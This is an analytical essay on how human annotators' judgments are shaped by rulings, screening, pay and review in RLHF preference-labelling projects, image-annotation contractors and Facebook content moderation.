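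Under Sparrow's medical rule, the chatbot must not offer medical advice and should suggest asking a doctor. Response A clearly breaks this rule. Response B doesn't break it yet, but if the parent replies with the child's age, Sparrow still can't name a dose. A response that sent the parent to a doctor would be better than both. The researchers and the lawyer had chosen the rule before the annotators arrived.

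The annotators learned how to apply the rules from a tutorial of five to ten practice tasks, each followed by the correct answer and an explanation. This can give annotators a common interpretation even if they never speak to one another. Unlike with a chat room, another team could take the same tutorial and check whether it leads to the same labels.

### Choosing the annotators

OpenAI screened candidate annotators for InstructGPT by asking them to flag sensitive text, rank responses, write answers to sensitive prompts, and name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and scored the written answers out of 7. They used soft cutoffs of about 75% agreement and a score of 6, but made the final choice subjectively.

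A test like this can remove dissent before any labelling begins. In a hypothetical pool, half of the candidates share the researchers' views on hard cases and match their choices 85% of the time, while the other half weigh things differently and match 65% of the time. If candidates must match at least 15 of 20 comparisons, about 93% of the first group will pass but only 25% of the second. The evenly divided pool becomes a team in which 79% share the researchers' views, so the labels move toward the researchers' preferences even if nobody issues a ruling.

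OpenAI had good reason to screen candidates, since some prompts were sensitive and it wanted people who would notice harmful responses. But a low score could mean either that a candidate was careless or that they were careful and disagreed.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried having crowdworkers review each other's choices. They found that people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because those topics made it harder to choose between the responses. Dismissing annotators for low agreement would have removed some of the hard cases along with the careless work. Anthropic avoided this by choosing people for how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were.

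DeepMind recruited native English speakers in the UK who had at least an undergraduate degree. It used their preference and rule labels only if they passed 75% of the comprehension checks, the same threshold OpenAI used. DeepMind's checks were examples whose answer should be clear to anyone who understood the task. They probably excluded fewer thoughtful dissenters than OpenAI's test did, because OpenAI's test used ordinary customer prompts for the rankings.

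### Testing InstructGPT on new annotators

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether they had merely fitted InstructGPT to the tastes of the 40 or so contractors who labeled its training data. They hired a second group from the same vendors, without a screening test, and used none of its labels for training. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the earlier model it was built from, about as often as the training annotators did.

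In another experiment, the researchers split their annotators into five groups. They trained a reward model on four of the groups, tested it on the fifth and repeated this until each group had been left out once. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the left-out groups and 72.4% of those made by the groups they were trained on.

The reward models' accuracy was only 2.8 percentage points lower on annotators whose labels they weren't trained on. This is good evidence that the models hadn't mostly learned the quirks of particular people, since accuracy should then have fallen by much more.

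But any ruling the researchers made in the chat room before the labelling would have applied to all five groups, so in this respect they weren't separate teams. If the researchers had ruled for B, the experiment would count the fifth group's choice of B as a correct prediction for new people. The experiment can therefore detect differences between annotators but not between teams.

The held-out annotators are a better test because they were new to the project and OpenAI hadn't screened them. How much better depends on what they were told. Ouyang and colleagues report where they came from and that they weren't screened, but not whether they could use the chat room or what earlier answers they had seen. If they worked from the same instructions and rulings as the original annotators, the test controls for personal taste and screening, but not for a shared interpretation of the instructions.

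The training annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, but this was a fairly easy comparison. People with very different views on medical caution could agree that a model that follows instructions is better than one that often doesn't.

Overall accuracy is not much help with hard cases either, because there are probably few of them. As a very rough guide, 7.9% of the prompts used to train the reward model were marked ambiguous and 6.9% sensitive. Suppose that the team's rulings determine the labels for 5% of all pairs, and that the original team always follows them while outsiders split evenly. A reward model that has learned the rulings would match the team's labels on all of those pairs and the outsiders' labels on half. Its overall accuracy would be only 2.5 points lower on the outsiders' labels, about the same drop as in the five-group experiment.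 If researchers scored those pairs separately, they would see accuracy fall from 100% to 50%.

Ziegler and colleagues had already called it "perilous" to have the same Scale annotators both train and evaluate a model. They warned that good results would show that the model had fitted the annotators' judgments, but not that those judgments captured what the researchers cared about.

### How much individual judgment survives?

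One objection is that annotators would agree nearly all the time if they were simply applying other people's rulings, and they don't. The projects report the agreement figures below. The last column corrects for chance, assuming that someone guessing would pick each option equally often.

| Project | Who is being compared | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 4 | about 60% | 0.47 |
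| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with annotators, story continuations | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with annotators, summaries | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 2 | about 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training annotators with each other | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Held-out annotators with each other | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
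| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | 2 | about 63% | 0.26 |
| Glaese and colleagues | Annotators with each other | 3 | 67% | 0.51 |

The projects used different tasks and sometimes excluded ties, so small differences between rows don't mean much. Glaese and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44, slightly below the rough figure here.

The objection is right that most of these labels can't be copies of a ruling. The unscreened annotators agreed with each other more often than the screened ones, so there is no sign that OpenAI's screening made its annotators unusually uniform. InstructGPT's instructions also seem to have been clear, since all 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey said it was clear what they were supposed to do. They may have understood the instructions and still disagreed about the responses.

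But an average agreement of 73% could come from very different patterns. Each annotator could have an 84% chance of picking the more popular response on every pair, or annotators could be unanimous on 45% of pairs and equally likely to pick either response on the rest. In the second case, rulings could have settled many of the unanimous pairs, and the average would still be 73%.

Disagreement does not always reflect individual judgment, either. Ziegler and colleagues point out that even people who understand a task the same way disagree when the responses are very similar, and preference projects compare many similar responses. A choice between two nearly identical summaries may not reflect a settled preference. Bai and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest available preference. This probably removed some guesses, along with some real but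 slight preferences.

A project would have to report agreement on hard cases before and after a ruling to show how much of the annotators' own judgment remains in those labels. If a ruling moves annotators from an even split to unanimity on 5% of pairs, average agreement across all pairs rises by only 2.5 points.

In the 2020 project, the researchers agreed with each other about as often as OpenAI's contractors later did. So when a researcher answers a question in the chat room, other researchers might have given a different plausible answer, but everyone then adopts the one given.

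Individual judgment may also remain in the labels but have little effect on the reward model. Bai and colleagues found that, on about 320 comparisons, their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This makes sense if training on thousands of choices works like averaging, which keeps whatever the crowdworkers share, including any rulings.

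### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne's three roles for annotators give a way to judge whether these procedures suit their purpose. Whether annotators are there to extend the designers' judgments, supply evidence or exercise authority affects nearly every choice in a project:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response fits company policy? | Designers' gold labels or agreement | One winner is usually enough |
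| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement | One winner is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule |

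For the fever question, a developer seeking extension could rely on its own guideline author. For evidence about the facts, it would do better to ask pediatric nurses what might happen if the child's age is guessed wrong. To learn what parents want, it would survey parents and keep any split in their answers. Under the authority role, it would ask a randomly chosen group of citizens and accept their answer even if its own staff disagreed.

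Coyne argues that some combinations of roles are incoherent. A developer can't give annotators authority and then remove the ones who disagree with it, because their authority depends on their independence. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because matching the designers' opinion is a different goal from finding the truth. The exception is when designers want annotators to track something other than the designers' own opinion, such as the views of the wider community. Authority and evidence combine more easily. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because the jurors were chosen at random.

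Mixing roles carelessly can make parts of a project work against each other, which Coyne calls self-defeat. It can also mislead the public. If a developer says its annotators judge independently but keeps control of their answers, some of the responsibility for a harmful response appears to shift to the annotators.

Coyne classes the three OpenAI papers as extension. This is easy to accept, since Stiennon and colleagues, for example, define their goal as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". Coyne classes the other two developers' papers as evidence, but the case for this is weaker. None of the five papers is an example of authority. Coyne's examples of authority come from other work, such as a method that lets developers choose which groups' labels count and in what proportion.

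Coyne's classification of Sparrow is the most doubtful. Coyne reasons that annotators detect something objective when they judge whether a response breaks a rule. But DeepMind's researchers wrote the rules, supplied the right answers in the tutorial and discarded labels from people who failed too many checks. Elsewhere, Coyne treats testing annotators against designers' gold labels as a clear sign of extension, and cites OpenAI's 75% cutoff as part of the case for classifying InstructGPT that way.

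Arguably, the checks covered only clear cases, and whether a response breaks a rule is a matter of fact once the rule has a fixed meaning. This argument works fairly well for the rule against threats, but less well for the rule against microaggressions (small slights against members of a group), on which annotators' agreement was low. Glaese and colleagues suggest that better instructions or training might raise agreement. If so, annotators would be learning the researchers' idea of a microaggression, which is extension.

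InstructGPT's developers asked candidate annotators for which groups they could recognize sensitive speech. Coyne objects that this looks like a search for independent evidence in a project built on extension, and doubts that any coherent mixture of the two explains it. But Ouyang and colleagues wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. If that sensitivity was part of what the designers cared about, the question seems to fit Coyne's own exception.

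Anthropic's project is harder to classify. Coyne classes it as evidence and treats the Slack channel as a minor case of self-defeat that may have been necessary for the work to run smoothly. The expanded instructions and the message about inaccuracy make the problem look bigger. An occasional crowdworker who never used Slack may have supplied independent evidence about harm, while a regular one who had just read the message may have been extending the researchers' view. Both kinds of label went into the same dataset, so classifying individual labels may make more sense than classifying whole projects.

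Coyne recommends separate annotation procedures for separate qualities. Labels for style could follow the designers' wishes, for example, while labels for offensiveness could follow community standards. Developers had already done some of this. Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness labels separately, and DeepMind trained one reward model on preferences and another on rule violations. Someone must still decide how much each quality counts when they conflict, as they do in the fever question. Coyne accepts this and thinks developers have to choose a role for that decision too.

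### Larger projects and missing records

More recent evidence about the leading companies comes partly from leaks. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media in September 2026, describes hundreds of contractors who were reading real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. Cox had seen instruction guides, Slack channels and the rating system.

The contractors read the user's prompt, summarized what they thought the user wanted, and then rated and critiqued several responses. The summary is useful because two people may prefer different responses only as a result of understanding the request differently. According to one guide, an excellent response is accurate, helpful and "appropriately warm". Other documents concern making ChatGPT less likely to flatter users or present itself as human. Contractors could easily disagree about how much warmth is appropriate,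 especially when they are also supposed to discourage flattery.

Some OpenAI projects use far more people than the InstructGPT team had. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes projects that can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the others' work. No researcher could answer that many people in one conversation, so most of them presumably get guidance from written guides, reviewers and each other.

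The leaked material shows contractors asking each other for advice, although Cox's example isn't about preferences. People post a colleague's work on Slack and ask whether AI wrote it, and the answer is usually yes. Reviewers were told not to explain their suspicions to the person who did the work, in case that helped the person hide AI use next time. These reports are good evidence that large projects have the means to settle hard cases together, but they don't directly show that contractors settle preference cases this way or that their answers reach the guideline author.

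One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they had chosen responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. Some disagreement between annotators may therefore not reflect individual judgment.

Some preference data is public. Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons, and Ziegler and colleagues published some of their labels. In 2025 the chipmaker NVIDIA released HelpSteer3-Preference, which contains more than 40,000 human-labelled comparisons covering science, programming, several languages and general requests. This dataset is small by industry standards. Also in 2025, Skywork assembled 40 million pairs and trained its Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models on 26 million of them. People verified some of the labels, and language models used this human guidance to curate the rest automatically. An interpretation that a few people settle on can spread this way to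 far more pairs than they could label themselves.

Even when developers publish the comparisons, they usually leave out the history behind them. Ouyang and colleagues reproduce long extracts from their instructions and acknowledge that the instructions changed, but they don't include the questions contractors asked in the chat room or the answers they got. Bai and colleagues print one Slack message from a daily correspondence. Neither paper identifies which labels came before or after a particular piece of guidance.

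This matters more because most InstructGPT comparisons had only one annotator, to save money. If a contractor picked A on the fever question on Monday and the researchers ruled for B on Tuesday, Monday's pair would usually have no second label to reveal the conflict. A dated list of rulings and the pairs each one affected would let someone find that label and decide whether to change it.

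## Fieldwork and interviews with annotators

Developers seldom publish the questions their annotators ask, so the best evidence about those exchanges comes from researchers who have watched annotators work or interviewed them at length. Sociologists were doing this kind of research well before anyone needed labels to train a model.

### Following instructions at a psychiatric clinic

Harold Garfinkel and his colleagues studied how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles decided which applicants to treat, a project he described in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). Two graduate students went through 1,582 patient folders and filled in a coding sheet for each. The researchers planned the usual check on how often the two students agreed, but they also looked at how the students arrived at their answers.

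The coders relied on what they already knew about how the clinic worked, even when a folder looked perfectly clear. They used that knowledge to satisfy themselves that they had recorded what really happened. This was awkward because the coding was meant to find out how the clinic worked.

The coders also made small allowances as they went along, such as letting a minor mismatch pass or reading an unwritten "unless" into a category. Garfinkel argued that more exact instructions wouldn't get rid of these allowances, because coders need them to work out how an instruction applies to the folder in front of them.

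Annotators would soon see cases that the fever ruling doesn't clearly cover. Suppose the guideline author writes, "Prefer the response that asks for the child's age." The next parent mentions "my toddler", and the one after that gives the child's weight but not the age. Annotators will have to decide whether the ruling applies, probably by considering its purpose.

If Garfinkel is right, nobody can fully obey Krippendorff's rule that coders should rely only on the written instructions. But the practical test behind the rule still works, because if strangers working from the same text produce the same labels, whatever they add to the text is something people like them already share.

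### Who answers a question

Garfinkel's students worked for the researchers who designed the study, while many annotators today work for a contractor, with several people between them and whoever wrote the guidelines.

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied two such contractors in 2019 that label images for other businesses. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighborhoods. The one in Sofia used about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East. The researchers watched the work for several weeks and drew on 24 interviews, including some with managers at other annotation companies and staff at a Berlin company that uses labelled images.

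A reviewer in Buenos Aires, whom the researchers call Elisabeth, said that annotators bring their questions to her. If she can't answer, she asks the team leader, who can ask a quality analyst, who can ask the client. The client has the final say, and Elisabeth assumed that it had its own hierarchy for deciding.

In Sofia, annotators marked damage on photographs of cars for a Spanish client. They picked the damaged part from a list, outlined the damage, and classified its type and severity. Ali, an annotator who also ran the project, answered questions on Slack and reviewed the pictures every day. When people's work was visibly inconsistent, he called them into the office. Eva, the company's founder, considered these "alignment meetings" essential because two people can easily interpret the same scratch differently.

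Ali didn't know what the labels were for and hadn't asked. Eva believed the client was building an app for reporting damage to insurers. Annotators could therefore get an answer about severity from someone who didn't know how the client would use the labels, although settling a hard case sensibly often requires knowing that.

In *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) found a similar chain in India. They interviewed 25 annotators, most of whom labelled images and video for self-driving cars, along with ten people who managed annotation projects and twelve who used the results. Only problems that annotators, quality checkers and team leads couldn't resolve among themselves reached the client. The project lead then passed the answer down to everyone.

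These exchanges took place in chat programs such as Microsoft Teams and WhatsApp, separately from the labelling software. That may be one reason rulings are so hard to trace afterwards, since nothing connects a conversation to the label unless somebody records the link.

Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) saw more discussion between equals. Their study draws on 160 hours of observation at two Indian annotation centres in the summer of 2022, and on conversations with 30 annotators, eight team leads and seven managers. Annotators would tilt a monitor towards the next desk and ask a colleague, for example, whether a shopper was picking up an apple or putting it back, or whether two products were the same if the sellers gave the color different names.

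In the most elaborate case, three or four annotators checked the bill of an adult who had taken three children into a shop without tills. The children kept putting things in the cart, and the adult kept taking them out. The annotators followed individual children through the video, then decided together whether the bill was right. The centre set its targets and scores as if every verdict belonged to one person.

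The routes compare as follows:

| Site | Where a question goes first | Whose answer prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires | A reviewer | The client's |
| Sofia | Ali, over Slack | The client's, usually through Eva |
| Indian companies in the interviews | Colleagues and senior staff | The client's, if the question gets that far |
| Two Indian centres | The next desk | The quality checker's, when a verdict comes up for review |

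Many questions presumably never reach the client. According to Wang and colleagues, one quality checker generally reviewed the work of four or five annotators. If a checker answers the fever question without passing it on, those annotators will share a ruling that other groups don't know about. A project with 100 annotators could have 20 or more such groups. Differences between them would resemble the item-by-team variance in the generalizability example, even though the developer would see everyone as one team with one guideline.

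New recruits can pick up these local readings without anyone stating them. When a deadline was close, some companies skipped the training for a new project, and late arrivals learned by sitting next to an experienced colleague and watching.

### Negotiation and imposition

A team of annotators can share an interpretation without having had much say in it. The annotators negotiated it if their arguments could have changed it; otherwise, the client imposed it.

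Both processes can produce unanimous labels, but the labels are evidence of different things. If annotators persuade the guideline author that a frightened parent needs a dose straight away, the ruling draws on what the annotators know about parents. If the author rules for B without hearing from them, a hundred labels for B reflect only the author's opinion.

Of the projects in these studies, a trial in Buenos Aires came closest to open negotiation. A large company asked several contractors to count the vehicles entering a gas station and let each define its own categories. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst watched the first video together. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. Annotators then proposed pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, which the team leader and the analyst approved. They wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances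 needed their own category.

Even here, the client strongly influenced the team without saying anything. The contractors were competing for a contract, and the quality analyst told Miceli and colleagues that the team tried "to guess what the client would value the most". In Coyne's terms, this is extension by guesswork. The team didn't particularly enjoy its freedom. Elisabeth said they weren't used to so much ambiguity, and several others worried about not knowing what the client expected.

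One annotator interviewed by Wang and colleagues had a distinction imposed on him after his team had labelled the grass beside roads. The client rejected the work because it didn't separate dry grass from gravel, a distinction that wasn't in the original guideline. The annotator objected that the two were hard to tell apart in some images, and that the distinction sometimes made no difference because a self-driving car would never get near grass on the far side of a fence. His superiors dismissed these objections as laziness, but both are good arguments, and the second is about whether the label measures anything the client needs.

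Only one annotator in that study described a suggestion that the client adopted, which was to add a magnifying-glass icon to the labelling software. The icon improved the software but did not change what any label meant.

Annotators had no direct channel to the engineers who used their labels, which made persuasion difficult. Two of the twelve engineers thought contact was unnecessary, but more thought the data would be better if they knew more about how people produced it.

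A ruling can also change what annotators believe. Elisabeth recalled being certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client told the team that everything was wrong. She concluded, "I had been wrong all along". If someone later asked for her own opinion of those items, she might well give the client's. So a developer can't count on recovering annotators' original judgments by asking after a ruling.

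Sometimes nobody asks a question. In another Sofia project, workers sorted faces in ordinary phone pictures by sex, age and ethnicity for a facial recognition product. The client's instructions fitted into a short email and allowed seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". None obviously covered people from the Middle East, where nearly all the company's workers came from. The age groups also overlapped, so a 16-year-old could be classed as either a girl or a woman.

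Ali found the task easy and remembered it as a project "nobody asked me about". When the researcher said it would be hard to tell whether somebody was over 65, Ali zoomed in on the skin around the person's eyes. A manager who looked for hard cases by counting questions would have concluded that this project had none.

Miceli and colleagues explain such acceptance with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a way of sorting the world that then seems natural, even to people who had no part in choosing it. Annotators accept the categories partly because they accept that whoever is paying knows best. Eva similarly said that her company usually went along with its clients because their interpretation was the one that made sense.

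This explanation fits the list of ethnicities well. It is less convincing for the damaged cars, since an annotator may label a part as a door because it is a door. It is also hard to test, because both complaints and contentment can look like signs of imposition. Researchers could test it by having annotators sort the faces into their own groups before seeing the client's list. If they came up with roughly the same groups, the list would have imposed little.

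Miceli and colleagues don't regard standardization as harmful in itself, and annotators at both companies said clear instructions made their work easier. A developer that wants labels to follow its own medical policy can reasonably impose that policy, but it shouldn't say the annotators negotiated it just because they were free to ask questions.

### Pay, rework and error scores

The freedom to ask questions is less useful to annotators who lose money or time by asking. The Sofia freelancers earned a fixed amount per picture, or sometimes per annotation, so they earned nothing extra for time spent waiting for an answer. The annotators in Buenos Aires had steady jobs with benefits but earned the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour.

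The people Wang and colleagues interviewed in India had daily targets, which companies tended to raise as soon as most of the team could meet them. One annotator's target rose from 30 images to 65. Rejected work came back the next morning, and correcting it didn't count towards that day's target. When a client adds a requirement after the fact, as with the dry grass, annotators can therefore end up working extra hours to make up for the gap in the guideline. None of those interviewed received extra pay for extra hours.

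At the two centres that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues observed, whenever a quality checker changed an annotator's verdict, the original counted as an error. Errors lowered the annotator's accuracy rate, which fed into a performance score from 1 to 4. The score also included speed and "goodwill", which covered how compliant the annotator was, among other things.

It was a mistake to take points from annotators just for picking A on the fever question, because they could have a good reason for that choice. Harvey and colleagues mention managers who made the same mistake when they refused to pay for labels with low agreement.

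Teju, an annotator, had to decide whether two product listings matched, but she couldn't tell whether the first was a film or a video game. Her colleagues took turns reading the descriptions, and none of them was sure either. One sensibly advised her to press the skip button, because a drop in accuracy would only lead to a meeting and a lecture for them.

Skipping hard items makes the agreement figures look better. Suppose annotators agree on 90% of ordinary items and 50% of hard ones, and 10 of every 100 items are hard. Overall agreement is 86%. If they skip eight of the ten hard items, agreement on the rest rises to 89%, even though no one's judgments have changed. The finished dataset also contains fewer of the cases where human judgment is most useful to a model.

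Consultation makes daily targets harder to meet. A team lead on the product-matching project mentioned a target of 250 products a day, which leaves less than two minutes per product in an eight-hour day. If four people spend five minutes discussing one listing, together they could have handled about ten others in that time.

The teams bargained openly with clients about speed. Before a new kind of task began, annotators tried it out and their managers proposed an hourly target, which the client had to approve. In one case the team considered 50 items an hour realistic and the client expected 60 to 70. Managers could not easily refuse, since they often hoped to win more work from the same client. So teams and clients mainly negotiated how fast to label, while people above the annotators mostly decided what the labels meant. The two are connected, because a team that has to accept a faster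 target has less time to ask questions.

People were adjusting their numbers to satisfy supervisors long before AI companies began measuring agreement between annotators. In 1966 the sociologist Julius Roth published an account of research assistants who were coding interactions between patients. They considered the categories arbitrary and dreaded the reliability check every two months. On checking days they conspired to reach a coefficient of 0.70 so that the project could continue. Roth attributed this to researchers handing tedious work to hired people who have no stake in the result, rather than to bad character.

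### Annotators who explain themselves

Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) studied judgments closer to those that language-model developers collect. For *Label from Somewhere*, they recruited 30 crowdworkers to rate the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretary and one for luxury skincare. The workers first thought about how their ethnicity, gender and abilities had affected their lives. After rating each advertisement, they highlighted the passages that mattered to them, linked these to parts of their identity and explained why. Five of them later gave hour-long interviews.

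These workers gave individual ratings instead of choosing between two responses, so the results don't transfer directly to preference labels. But each person worked alone, without a chat room or a reviewer, which makes the study a useful contrast with the annotation companies.

Some people's judgments changed even without a ruling. One woman rated the job advertisement "very fair", but while explaining her rating she noticed that it asked for native English speakers and thought this might discriminate against fluent bilinguals. Both judgments were her own, but a dataset that kept only the rating would have left out her later doubt.

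Other differences would have been hard to interpret from ratings alone. The skincare advertisement promised "flawless fairness". One participant said this made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another took it as an insult to her appearance. The first was responding to what the product offered and the second to what the text implied about her, so they were in effect answering different questions.

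The explanations weren't always informative. One person highlighted the word "exclusive" and wrote only that the text used it, leaving it unclear whether she approved. Another didn't mention that she approved of a passage because she thought it was obvious. A few wrote almost nothing. Arzberger and colleagues interpret this as a decision not to put more effort or emotion into the task. That is plausible, but such a decision is hard to distinguish from haste.

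The design of the task influenced what participants noticed, even though they neither negotiated their judgments nor received a ruling, so their explanations don't show preferences unaffected by the study. The researchers deliberately filled both texts with cues about fairness and had participants think about their identities before rating anything. There was no comparison group without these exercises, so nobody can say how many judgments the exercises changed. Participants took 32 minutes on average to give two ratings, which cost about £4.80 at £9 an hour.

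### From images to preferences

The fieldwork at annotation companies mostly concerns pictures and video. Its findings about who may speak to the client should carry over to preference labels better than some others, because that depends on the contract and the size of the project rather than on whether the item is a photograph or a chatbot's reply. The OpenAI projects described in 404 Media's leaked documents also have reviewers and Slack channels. InstructGPT's contractors were better placed because they could ask the researchers directly.

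The content of the disputes may carry over less well to preference labeling. An annotator who is told to separate grass from gravel can point at the image and show that it can't be done. The fever question is partly a matter of policy, so an annotator who prefers A has less evidence to show. If anything, this would make imposition easier when annotators label preferences than when they label images.

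Employers also influenced what the researchers could see. Both companies that Miceli and colleagues visited required non-disclosure agreements, and the founder in Sofia helped select the people they interviewed. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues got access through a partnership with the company that ran the centres. Wang and colleagues recruited through agencies instead, but the pandemic limited them to video calls, so they couldn't watch anyone label. The three studies agree closely about who is in charge, but they aren't entirely independent. Ding Wang worked on both of the Indian ones, and each later study builds on the earlier work.

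None of them counted how many labels a ruling changed. The dry-grass decision might have affected a few hundred images or most of the dataset. The client could have found out by comparing the rejected work with the corrected version.

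## How content moderators settle the meaning of rules

Rulings are easier to trace in content moderation, the job of deciding which posts break a website's rules. As in a labelling project, many people apply one written policy to a stream of cases and look for guidance when the policy doesn't settle a case. But moderation affects what the public can say online, so journalists, lawyers and regulators have spent years finding out how moderators decide. Facebook is probably the best-documented example.

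### From gut feeling to rulebook

In its early years, Facebook gave moderators about a page of guidance listing things to delete, including Hitler and naked people. Charlotte Willner, an early moderator, recalled that most of her training amounted to being told to remove whatever made her feel bad. The moderators were mostly recent graduates in California and many of the users were American students, so similar things probably made both groups feel bad.

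That changed as Facebook gained users abroad and hired moderators in Dublin and Hyderabad. In 2009 Dave Willner, another employee, drafted about 15,000 words of rules meant to lead every moderator to the same verdict. He thought that forty students told to delete racist speech would disagree about what was racist, so he based the rules on things moderators could see. He later explained that people can't consistently delete photos of ugly clothes, but they can delete photos of orange hats. Similarly, moderators were to treat a threat as credible if it gave at least three of four details: time, place, method and target.

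Facebook soon tested this approach by accident. Trainers gave a new team in India a list of visible features that made a picture too sexual, but the list ended with an instruction to remove anything else that felt pornographic. Within a day or two, the team was removing pictures of open-mouthed kissing, which Facebook's policy staff considered incorrect. In Harvey and colleagues' terms, the cause was subjectivity rather than error, because the moderators had followed the instruction but had a different idea of what felt pornographic.

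Facebook wrote its internal rules first, then a shorter public version called the Community Standards. Two editions of the internal rulebook that leaked in 2012 each began with a list of recent changes, on subjects as specific as pictures of animals' insides. By 2018 the internal rulebook was more than eighty pages long.

Some rulings covered a single image. In 2016 Facebook removed a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. According to *Custodians of the Internet*, Facebook already had a policy on that photograph, and trainers had shown it to moderators as an example of a post to remove, though much of the press took the removal for a thoughtless or automatic decision. Facebook reversed the decision after a public outcry. From then on, a moderator who left the photograph up because of its historical importance would no longer have been wrong.

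### Looking for the current answer

By 2018 Facebook had about 7,500 content reviewers. In the post *Hard Questions*, Silver (2018), a Facebook vice president, wrote that the company wanted to keep reviewers' personal perspectives out of their decisions entirely. In theory, two people reviewing the same post would always decide the same way. Silver thought that if they didn't, the policy might not be prescriptive enough. Vice reported the same year that Facebook had tested telling moderators to use their judgment but left that wording out.

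Silver described an orderly system for teaching moderators the rules, with at least 80 hours of live instruction, guidance from leaders at each office, and weekly check-ins with policy experts. In *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019), a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated Facebook posts in Phoenix, described a messier system. Facebook replied that their stories didn't reflect most contractors' daily experience, so the accounts are best treated as evidence of what could happen at one site.

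These moderators had the written guidelines, which by then included a 15,000-word collection of answers called Known Questions. Written rulings like these are roughly what Krippendorff would want. Other guidance was harder to track. Official policy changes usually came every other Wednesday, but smaller instructions appeared almost daily, often on an internal version of Facebook that ranked posts by engagement rather than date. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, managers told moderators to remove a video and then, a few hours later, to leave it up. Moderators followed whichever post they saw. Six people told Newton they had made mistakes because of an outdated post.

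During breaking news, moderators also tried to agree among themselves on whether a graphic image should come down. Sometimes managers thought the moderators had agreed on the wrong answer and walked around the floor correcting them. An interpretation the moderators agreed on lasted only as long as management accepted it.

Moderators' questions didn't always reach Facebook because, they said, Cognizant's managers discouraged them from raising issues with the client, apparently for fear of annoying it. The contractor therefore set some policy itself. When the rules didn't explicitly cover images of erotic choking, a team leader decided that moderators should allow them unless the fingers pressed into the skin. This ruling was easy to apply, but another contractor could have chosen a different one, and users couldn't have found out about either.

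### Accuracy as agreement with an auditor

Facebook told its contractors to put the accuracy score above everything else. A quality checker at Cognizant reviewed 50 or 60 of the roughly 1,500 decisions a moderator made each week, and Facebook employees then reviewed some of the checker's verdicts. A decision counted as accurate if the reviewers agreed with it. Choosing the wrong reason for removing a post counted as an error even when removing it was correct.

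A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel complained that "accuracy is only judged by agreement". He pointed out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision would count as correct.

In February 2019, the accuracy target in Phoenix was 95%, and the site was at about 92%. Later that year, Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that Cognizant's site in Tampa regularly missed a target of 98%. In 2018, Vice had reported that Facebook's goal was an error rate below 1%. On 10 million posts a week, a 1% error rate would mean about 14,000 mistakes a day. The company-wide goal and the contractors' scores may have been based on different measures, so these figures don't show a trend.

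Individual scores were also noisy, and a score below 95% put a moderator's job at risk. If auditors would uphold 97% of a moderator's decisions after checking them all, a weekly sample of 55 would still include at least three errors about 23% of the time by chance. Three errors bring the score down to 94.5%.

Moderators therefore had good reason to dispute every error, and they called doing so "getting the point back." By 2019 Cognizant required a more senior colleague to approve an appeal before it went to the quality checker. Company rules prohibited moderators from lobbying the checkers in person, but some did it anyway. One checker, Randy, said that moderators had waited at his car several times in a year to intimidate him into changing a verdict. He started bringing a gun to work. Some moderators who had lost too many points appealed to Facebook, but it didn't always answer before Cognizant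 fired them.

A moderator who reads a post the same way as before can lose points because the rule has changed. In January 2019, Facebook told moderators to make allowances for posts expressing hatred toward a gender if the writer had recently gone through a romantic upheaval. After the update, "I just broke up with my boyfriend, and I hate all men" no longer broke the rules, though "I hate all men" on its own still did.

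Suppose a moderator removes the post about the boyfriend the day before the update and an identical post the day after. An auditor marks the first removal correct and the second wrong, although the moderator understood both posts the same way. Her colleague removes the first post, leaves the second up and is marked correct on both. If half the team has missed the update, the moderators split evenly on such posts, much as the annotators did on the fever question. An auditor who has also missed the update will mark the second removal correct, although it is wrong under the updated rules.

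The update also creates new hard cases, as Garfinkel would have expected. When someone writes that her husband left her last spring and she hates all men, moderators have to decide whether last spring counts as recent.

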